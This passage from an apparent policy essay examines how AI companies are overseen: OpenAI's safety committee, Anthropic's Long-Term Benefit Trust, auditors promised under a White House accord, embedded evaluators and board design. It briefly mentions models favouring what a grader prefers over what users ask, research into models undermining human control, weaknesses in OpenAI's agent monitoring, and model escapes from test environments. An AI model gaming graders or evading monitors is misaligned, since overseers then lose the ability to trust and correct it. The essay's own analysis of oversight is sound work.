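OpenAI has not named any release that the committee delayed. Kolter's testimony about two requests for a delay remains the best public evidence that the committee has used its authority. The committee had the final say on the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Kolter had not commented publicly on the safety incidents of the preceding months, and OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked for his view of them.

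A charter cannot show whether a veto goes unused because managers fear the committee or because the committee defers to them, and even a long record hardly helps to tell which. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feared committee refuses only one launch in 50, because managers withdraw the other bad proposals themselves, and that a deferential committee never refuses. The feared committee would have a 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, chance of refusing none of 20 launches. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of committee equally likely should therefore, after seeing no vetoes in 20 launches, still think there is a 40 per cent chance (0.67 / 1.67) that the committee is the feared kind.

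Evidence from before the formal decision would be much more useful. If OpenAI published the safety tests that the committee asked for and the changes managers made as a result, readers could better judge whether a committee that never refused a launch had deterred unsafe launches or deferred to managers. A short list, or one with only trivial changes, would suggest deference.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed. Kolter's later testimony is better evidence against Weissman's claim, if the committee asked for those delays against the managers' wishes. OpenAI responds to such critics by pointing to its structure and its people. The OpenAI Foundation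 credits the two attorneys general with strengthening the framework and says that members who challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it until they learn of a decision that those members changed.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic built outside control into its share structure. It is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit. When it introduced the Trust in 2023, Anthropic said it did not think this was enough, because the form makes directors accountable only to shareholders. The Trust's power to elect directors was meant to widen that accountability.

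When Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined, Anthropic said that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees serve one-year terms, according to the company's published description. The company cannot simply dismiss a trustee it dislikes, but a trustee who annoys the others could be gone within a year. Members of Meta's Oversight Board and governors of the Federal Reserve have much longer terms. Turnover has been high. Christiano, one of the five founding trustees, left in 2024 for the government's AI safety institute. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson had left by the time Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge. By July 2026 the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only founding trustee left.

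The newest trustees are Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. Both men are distinguished, but neither is known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Anthropic says Bernanke will also help with its economic research. That may keep him well informed, but he will be contributing to the work of a company he is supposed to watch from outside.

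### A majority of seats

The Trust's power over the board grew in stages as Anthropic reached time and funding milestones. By 2026 it could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The Trust's other appointees, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, had only half the votes, although Yoshino and Lemos, the two members of Meta's Oversight Board, wrote in July that directors appointed by the Trust "now hold a board majority". In October, loops reported the empty seat.

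Anyone who read only the rules would have thought that the Trust's appointees could outvote the other directors, but for at least four months they could not, because the Trust had left a seat empty. The company did not cause this by rewriting a charter or overruling a trustee. Anthropic did not say in its announcement about Liddell who had chosen him, so loops had to work out the list of the Trust's appointees by elimination.

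In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic promises the Trust a majority of the "authorized" directors, a term that counts board seats whether or not they are filled.

The Trust's influence on a particular release is indirect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says that the Trust can block important decisions, but usually only through its directors. According to loops, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation requires it to notify the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else or before a majority of its shares change hands. The Trust could then ask its directors to intervene, or replace them if they refused.

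### Who can overrule the Trust

A large enough majority of shareholders can amend the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The lawyers who designed the Trust called this a failsafe. Their argument was reasonable, because nobody had tried such a structure before, and trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise do great damage and nobody could remove them.

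The planned listing will change who holds the votes. A company owned by the seven founders will receive a single Class F share, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and on electing the directors the Trust does not choose. Employees will receive Class E shares, which carry a vote only on certain limited matters. Neither class carries any claim on profits. Mowshowitz's reading is that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which suggests that the Trust's future is one of those limited matters. If so, it is mainly the company's own managers and staff who could undo the Trust, whereas critics in 2023 worried mostly about outside investors.

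Anthropic's founders and staff could form a coalition like the one that defeated OpenAI's board. OpenAI's staff and the chief executive they supported had no legal right to overrule the directors, but did so by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff could do much the same by voting. To prevent this, the Trust would have to persuade enough employees that the founders were wrong, and OpenAI's directors failed to win over their own staff in this way.

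Employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). This keeps competitors' staff from voting on Anthropic's future, but it would hardly discourage a mass walkout like the one OpenAI faced, because the shares have no financial value. But the employees' ordinary shares could be worth a great deal. Once the company is listed, employees will be able to see each day how much a dispute between the Trust and the founders is costing them. Kahn expects the listing to put growing pressure on the company's unusual structure.

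The Trust's long-term position is stronger. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. Until then, it has a majority of the board, but the founders' share keeps it from having final authority.

### What Anthropic has and has not published

For three years the most common complaint about the Trust was that outsiders could not read its rules. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Yoshino and Lemos wrote of "near-total opacity". The Wall Street Journal report of 22 October 2026 still described the rules as undisclosed.

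Rijo reports that four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement. Securities law requires a company to disclose important contracts before it sells shares to the public, so the listing probably did more for openness than the critics had. The filing may still omit a private Voting Agreement, which loops had inferred the Trust was party to and which might bind it to choose directors in certain ways. Rijo's summary of the exhibits does not mention one.

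The published rules do not show how Anthropic's trustees have used them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped most of its pledge to stop training models that it could not make safe. By then the Trust had existed for more than two years and had put directors on the board. The trustees may have thought the pledge had become unrealistic, or they may have objected and been overruled. The company's annual Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026) opens with its president saying she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", and ends with about two pages of commentary from the Trust. A more convincing record would list the trustees' advice on major decisions and show when the company rejected it.

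Anthropic's best defence is that it gave the Trust power over the board though no regulator required it to, and kept that power when it prepared to sell shares to investors who might have preferred a simpler company. If the structure had been only for show, Anthropic could easily have abandoned it then. The critics' best reply is that the founders gave themselves a controlling share at the same time, so Anthropic gave up very little that the founders would need in a dispute.

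### Six companies promise a committee meeting

Other companies may soon have board committees. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the White House. The accord had no deadlines at first, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates in December. Along with hiring outside auditors, each company will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review whether it is complying with the accord.

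The companies and the White House can fairly say that a dated promise is easier to check than a general one, because reporters can ask in February whether each committee met and who was on it. A director who has formally reviewed the company's safety controls will also find it harder to claim ignorance if those controls fail.

The companies promised outright to hire an auditor, but they promised only to aim for a meeting. The commitment includes no power to halt a release, no duty to publish the committee's findings, and no stated penalty for missing the date. At OpenAI, either the foundation's Safety and Security Committee or the company's audit and risk committee might do the job, but only the first is known to have power over releases. Anthropic would need a committee of directors, because its trustees do not sit on the board.

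Under American stock exchange rules, a director chosen by the controlling shareholder can still count as independent. The rules roughly require only that the director not work for the company or have close financial ties to it. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on its board. Anthropic's founders will have similar control over the seats that the Trust does not fill.

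The timetable leaves the committees little to review. The companies must hire their auditors by 31 December and put minimum safety standards in place by 31 January, which is also the target date for the committee meeting. A committee could meet on time and find the standards already in force and the auditor a month into its work.

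## Outside evaluators, auditors and industry standards bodies

The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire will do a different job from an advisory council. A council gives its opinion of a plan, and a company can disagree with an opinion without being wrong. An auditor or evaluator inspects something and reports a finding that managers cannot dismiss as a difference in values, for example that a monitoring system misses a third of the activity it is meant to cover. But a finding has little force if the inspector saw only part of the system, the company can keep the report private, or nobody has to act on it.

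### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to arrange inspections comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the pollutants in its water and smoke and sent the results to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

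Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories to move to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500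 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges took readings at factories in both groups. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

| All pollutants | Old system | New system |
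|---|---|---|
| Readings that were really within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reading reported as clean really was | 66% | 92% |

The last row assumes that auditors reported every clean reading as clean. Without an audit, the regulator could have put the chance that a reading was within the limit at 56 per cent. A clean report from an auditor hired by the factory raised that chance only to 66 per cent.

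The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer clean readings at the factories the researchers had assigned to them. The main problem was therefore the old arrangement, and improving it did not require replacing the auditors with more honest people.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Capping a few very high readings at other factories reduces this difference to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, and the proportion of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for those far above the limit, so honest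 reports changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Why auditors please their clients

A factory that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, and auditors who want more work have a reason to become known for leniency, even without bribes. In an invented example, an auditor would lose a $2 million contract by reporting a fault, and a false report has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed. The auditor then has a financial reason to be honest only if exposure would cost more than $40 million. If instead someone re-checks a fifth of all reports and always catches false ones, the figure falls to $10 million. If the factory has no say in who gets the next contract, the auditor loses nothing by reporting the fault.

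Duflo and colleagues introduced the main changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, re-checks achieve less if auditors can still win work through a reputation for leniency, and an assigned auditor needs a fee that covers the laboratory tests. There is weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect, because auditors under the new system reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the bonus began.

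The same conflict of interest arises outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Gujarat's solution may be harder to copy in AI. An engineering college can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment and compare it with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model is deceptive. Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, while only a few organisations can investigate an advanced AI model from the inside.

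### The auditors promised to the White House

Under their voluntary accord with the White House, the six companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December. By the same date, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

This is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. Each company hires its own auditor, and the dated commitments do not provide for anyone to re-check or publish the auditor's work. In one respect the accord is weaker, because the old system measured every factory against limits set by law, while the AI companies have promised to adopt minimum "internal" standards. If one company requires itself to monitor every AI agent its staff use and another only half, both could pass.

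A company could also benefit from telling customers that it has external safety audits before the auditor has found anything. Any company that mentions an audit in public should therefore have to publish the standard the auditor used, the parts of the business the auditor examined and the full conclusions, with redactions only for security.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can learn about these procedures by testing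 the finished product.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. The four evaluators OpenAI named in November are Apollo Research; Transluce; Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies the inner workings of models; and METR, a research organisation that assesses what advanced models can do and how dangerous they might be.

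Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried employee might well decide to say nothing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

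Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, does not mention the pledge. If so, the companies' promise to hire auditors may lead them to do little that they were not already doing.

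The pilot differs from the Gujarat design mainly because OpenAI chose the evaluators. Access to unreleased models is valuable to a research organisation, and one that embarrasses OpenAI might not be invited back, even if it takes no money, as Transluce does not. But these organisations would lose their credibility if they missed or hid a serious problem. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI and reported unflattering results, including that models can increasingly favour whatever a grader prefers over what users ask for. In 2026 METR also examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and published the weaknesses it found.

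Limited access could still produce a misleading report. Apollo's team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can reveal such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the restrictions could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. OpenAI might then be able to say that independent experts spent four months in its offices and found no proof of a problem.

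Apollo has some protection against this, because OpenAI agreed that it could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests another protection, in which the company would make specific safety claims and the evaluators would try to prove or disprove each one in public. For example, the company might claim that its monitoring covers every internal use of the model, which evaluators could disprove. If the claim held up, the company would have evidence for that claim only, so it would find it harder to present the result as proof that its models are safe. This works only if someone other than the company can add claims, because otherwise the company could submit just the ones it expects to pass.

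In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that would put evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. A company could not end this arrangement when it became inconvenient, and the government could act on the findings. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a good law would also prevent companies from choosing their own evaluators.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, suggested that AI companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and would be glad to find faults, whereas the usual bias is toward overlooking them. But they might exaggerate what they found or quietly agree to test each other leniently.

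### A standards body modelled on a financial regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could decide what all these inspectors look for. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the organisation by early 2027, without government oversight.

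According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, the AI safety authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself.

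The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, nonprofit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. FINRA writes rules, sends its own examiners into firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Its money comes mainly from compulsory member fees. Industry representatives sit on its board, but people from outside the industry must outnumber them.

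The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, a self-regulator. The SEC reviews FINRA's rule changes and can reject them, hears appeals against its penalties, and inspects its work.

The firms FINRA inspects pay into a common fund, as in Gujarat's new system, and cannot choose a more lenient inspector. This lessens the apparent conflict of interest in paying for their own inspection. A firm that dislikes FINRA's findings cannot withhold its fee and stay in business. If the AI authority relied on voluntary contributions from three companies, each company might be able to threaten a large part of the authority's budget by leaving.

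| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who checks the inspector | Who can force a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges | The state regulator |
| White House accord | The AI company | The AI company | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI | Transluce works unpaid | Nobody named | OpenAI |
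| FINRA | FINRA | Brokerage firms, through compulsory fees | The SEC | FINRA and the SEC |
| Planned AI authority | Not settled | Not settled | No government oversight planned | Not settled |

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to 李, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This weakens the charge that they designed the authority to keep the government out. But the authority would still lack federal oversight, and a company that joined for honest reasons could still use its membership as a defence after an accident.

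Independent leaders will be hard to find. 李 lists Paul Christiano and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, among the people considered as scientific advisers, though the group had not approached everyone on its list. Both are well qualified, but Christiano sits on the OpenAI committee that can halt releases, and METR might seek the authority's accreditation. The field is so small that excluding everyone with such connections would exclude much of its expertise.

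Some critics fear that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. The authority could also miss much of the risk, because those developers and Meta are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Someone who had worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, told 李's source that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation. That explanation is close to the view that safety boards are a way to shift blame.

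Accrediting auditors would be useful even if the authority did nothing else. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and fines them. But the companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the SEC had supported the idea.

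Even government inspection can give false comfort. SEC staff examined Bernard Madoff's business several times without discovering his enormous fraud. In 2009 the agency's inspector general concluded that these examinations had made Madoff more credible and encouraged more people to invest with him.

### Verification bills in Congress

Two proposals in the House of Representatives would make outside checks mandatory. One is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supported in September. Rubio-Licht reports that the act would require the most advanced AI companies to include outside evaluators in their development process.

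The other is the Obernolte and Trahan (2026) draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which the two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, circulated for discussion in June. It would create licensed "independent verification organizations" to check whether developers followed the law and had adequate safeguards. A federal centre for AI standards could analyse their reports. The draft would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation, which would help auditors, since employees often know where to look. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026.

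Unlike the White House accord, the draft sets a legal standard for auditors to apply, but the standard is lenient. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model with $300 billion in expected benefits and a 2 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage would pass easily, because the expected damage is $40 billion. It would pass even if the people who would suffer the damage received few of the benefits. An auditor could honestly approve the model, and the company could then describe it as independently verified despite that risk.

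The draft also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. An equally dangerous model trained with less computing power would fall outside the definition.

### Keeping a clean report from becoming a shield

In the laboratory experiments, people mostly punished whoever made the final choice, and an audited company still decides whether to release its model. An auditor is therefore unlikely to take most of the blame for a bad release. A clean report still helps the company, which can cite it as evidence that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

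That protection would be strongest if a law barred people from suing a company that had passed an audit. Suppose a product has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident for which the company would owe $1 billion. Immunity would then be worth $50 million to the company, giving it even more reason to look for a lenient auditor. Courts could instead treat an audit as evidence that the company had taken care, and give it more weight the more freely the auditor could investigate. Companies would then have a reason to open their records, because a narrow inspection would give them very little legal protection.

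Auditors could also be held liable for what they report. Full liability for an AI disaster would bankrupt a small research organisation, so most would refuse the work and leave it to large firms with good lawyers. A narrower rule would punish only auditors who knowingly or recklessly gave a false finding, or who hid the limits of their access. It would not punish honest mistakes, because nobody yet knows how to measure many of the risks.

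Companies need a similar rule about what they leave out. American securities law forbids a company to mislead investors with a statement that is true but omits an important fact. A listed AI company might break that law if it told investors it had passed an outside review without mentioning that the reviewers could not see its most dangerous models. Users who own no shares would need separate protection.

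A company that publishes audit reports in full can still hide unfavourable ones if it can keep the audits themselves secret. If each auditor independently has a 50 per cent chance of missing a particular flaw, a company that secretly hires three has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting at least one report that misses it. Requiring companies to announce each audit before it starts would prevent this. Transluce and Apollo have both announced their OpenAI pilots and what they intend to examine, so outsiders will notice if a report never appears.

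None of these rules requires a company to fix the problems an auditor finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" without mandatory repairs, a way to tell the right people about failures, and a clear division of responsibilities. The law could require an auditor who finds a serious fault to notify a regulator. It could also require the company to delay the release until it had fixed the fault or persuaded the regulator that the auditor was wrong.

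## Which design features give a board real power

Until a law forces AI companies to fix what auditors find, outsiders can hold back a release only if the company gives them that power. Researchers and members of Meta's Oversight Board have published advice on how companies can do this.

### The published proposals

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is the most detailed guide, and it sets out five choices a company must make. The first is what the board is responsible for, such as reviewing releases, checking how the company manages risk or hearing from whistleblowers. The others are the board's legal structure, who its members are, how they vote and whether their decisions are binding, and what money, information and outside expertise the board receives.

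Schuett and colleagues recommend few options outright because they think the right design depends on the company. On legal structure, they say a separate organisation can bind the company by contract and is harder to pressure, but it takes longer to learn how the company works, and they expect few companies to agree to one. A board of employees gets information more easily, but senior managers can disband it. They also warn that a company's other teams may check risks less carefully if they rely on the board to do it.

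Yoshino and Lemos want, at a minimum, irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, members from around the world, published reasons, a clear line between binding decisions and advice, and a public response from the company to both. The board should have a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change, and it should judge the company by standards that managers cannot rewrite for convenience, such as international human rights law. The founding member of Meta's board adds in Just Security that an oversight body should be able to act before harm occurs and should not depend on one company for money.

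Nossel's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* applies similar ideas to users. Anthropic has published a long document, which it calls a constitution, on how its Claude models should behave. Nossel credits the company for this but objects that users get no appeals, remedies or independent review. Nossel argues that a user Claude refuses to help with a political question should be able to find out why and contest the refusal. Handling such appeals is closer to the Oversight Board's work on individual posts than to deciding whether a model is safe to release.

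In its October letter to AI companies, the Oversight Board wrote that any oversight body needs diverse members, cannot work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees, according to Sina Finance (2026). The board has an interest in giving this advice because it wants to work with AI companies. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that no AI company has publicly taken up the idea. Nossel concedes that the board's powers are "sharply limited", but neither the list by Yoshino and Lemos nor the one in Just Security includes a right to inspect documents or question staff, even though Meta's misleading account of cross-check was one of the board's worst problems.

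People who evaluate AI systems have almost the opposite priorities. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. It does not ask for any power to stop a release. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared this letter with three others and found that all four treated independent oversight as essential but had few signatories in common. This limited overlap may be one reason the proposals rarely combine an evaluator's access with a board's authority.

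### Which decisions reach the board

A board can stop a release only if it knows about it. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, a coalition of more than 250 campaigners and organisations urged the board's members to resign together after Meta bypassed them in January 2025.

To prevent this, a charter can list events that go to the board automatically, such as a model reaching a set level of hacking ability, a failed safety test or an escape from a test environment. Board members, outside evaluators and employees should also be able to raise matters themselves, because managers could otherwise avoid the list by describing a new model as a minor update. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency.

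Companies will object that this is too slow. Meta's board has 30 days even for urgent cases, which is a long time if a rival is about to launch. The charter could meet much of this objection by giving the board ten days to decide, starting when it receives complete test results so that managers can't use up the time by holding them back. If the company has to convince the board that the model is safe enough, the board only needs time to check the company's evidence.

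Suppose the ten days cost the company $200 million in sales. The review would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by more than two percentage points. It would not be worthwhile for a product that could do little damage, which is a good reason to keep the list of events short.

### Making decisions binding

Only a veto can stop managers who have heard the board's objections and decided to go ahead anyway, as Axon's chief executive did with the armed drones. Its main disadvantage is that a mistaken or overcautious board can block a useful product.

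An outside board usually needs a contract to get a veto. Schuett and colleagues warn that even with a contract, the board cannot force the company to comply, because the worst legal consequence is liability for breach. If the penalty were $50 million and an early launch were worth $500 million, the company could treat the penalty as a fee. A court might order the company to wait, but only if the board learned of the plan in time. The contract should therefore require notice before every major release, especially if the company plans to let people download the model, because it could not take back the downloaded copies.

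Directors' legal duties are a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law makes directors responsible for managing a company unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Directors who promised to obey outsiders on everything might be giving up decisions that the law requires them to make. A narrow veto reduces the problem, because the safety board could hold back a dangerous model but could not tell the company what to build or whom to hire. Shareholders could also write the veto into the certificate. OpenAI instead used a contract with the foundation that controls it.

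Schuett and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which the directors can override the board if at least the same proportion of them vote to do so. If a safety board voted six to three against a release, five of a company's seven directors would have to vote to overrule it. The directors, who are legally responsible, would keep the final say, but they could overrule the board just when it matters most. The charter should at least require them to publish their reasons each time.

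### Choosing members and paying for their work

A company that cannot overrule its board may still be able to replace its members. Schuett and colleagues favour having a separate committee choose the first members and letting the board choose their successors. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and the member's decisions should never count as such a reason.

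Staggered terms also protect a board by slowing a takeover. Suppose a hostile chief executive gained control of appointments to a nine-member board. If three seats came up each year, the chief executive would need two rounds of appointments, a year apart, to get a majority. If every member had a one-year term, as Anthropic's trustees do, and all the terms ended together, one round would be enough.

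Stronger charter protections for board members also make them harder to hold to account. A board that picks its own successors can become a closed group, and if members can be removed only for misconduct, they can keep their seats despite poor judgement. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a central organisation could oversee the boards of several companies, but then someone would have to oversee that organisation. Term limits and published votes are more modest safeguards. Published votes would show who made a bad decision, and term limits would restrict how long those members could stay, though neither would prevent the decision.

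Outsiders may also know too little about the technology. Axon paid its advisers $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and scheduled only two official meetings a year. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues looked at existing external boards and found none that seemed to require full-time work. They observe that senior members have more influence with a company's leaders, but that junior people often do the work. A part-time board therefore needs its own technical staff, or money to hire outside experts, more than it needs another well-known academic.

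A company that controls the budget can weaken a board without dismissing anyone. Meta's irrevocable trust protects only money already paid in, so a stronger rule would require the trust to always hold enough for three years of spending. For a board that costs $30 million a year, that would be $90 million. If the company stopped paying, the members would have three years to find another source. But a board with guaranteed money has less reason to stay useful.

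The Just Security article proposes that the whole industry pay into a fund for boards, similar to the funds that expanded internet access. No single company could then cut a board's funding because it disliked the board's decisions, though companies that disliked strict boards could together press for a smaller budget. A board also needs cases to decide, and Platformer found that Meta was sending its board fewer of them.

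### Information, publication and replies

Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a board with a veto but no information of its own will approve most of what managers propose. Schuett and colleagues describe how a company can mislead a board without lying, for example by sending documents late or burying the important part in a very long one. They advise boards to cross-check several sources and build good relationships with a few trusted employees. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be able to communicate directly with a company's directors and oversight bodies, so that managers cannot edit bad news first.

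Employees will speak openly only if they feel safe. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its other oversight bodies after the company fired them from its safety and alignment staff. They feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. Their letter gives one side of a dispute, but even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them, a committee that relies on frightened staff will learn about problems late. A confidential channel to the board and a rule against punishing anyone who uses it would help.

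Companies worry that outsiders with this much access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. They can reduce the risk by having outsiders work on the company's own machines and sign confidentiality agreements, as employees do. Publication is a harder problem, since a report on how testers defeated a safeguard could teach criminals to do the same. The AI Evaluator Forum would give companies a limited time to redact reports, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Without the time limit, a company could delay a critical report until after the launch. "Intellectual property" could cover almost anything, so someone other than the company should settle disputes about redactions.

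The right to publish prevents a company from overruling its board in secret. It is probably the most useful power a body without a veto can have, as the influence of America's transport investigators suggests. But managers may speak less freely to people who can quote them.

A company can still ignore what a board publishes, so the charter should require the company to reply publicly by a deadline. The reply gives outsiders a record to check, but a company can satisfy this rule with an empty letter. The rule is harder to evade if the company must accept or reject each point, give evidence and set a date for any promised change. The founding member of Meta's board would also like the board to present its annual report to Meta's directors and make it available to shareholders before their annual meeting.

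The Just Security article cites a study of 52 listed American companies to show that investors might care about oversight. Companies with formal accountability structures for risks to society had steadier share prices. This is weak evidence that oversight calms investors, because well-run companies may have both accountability structures and steady share prices.

### Protecting the board's existence

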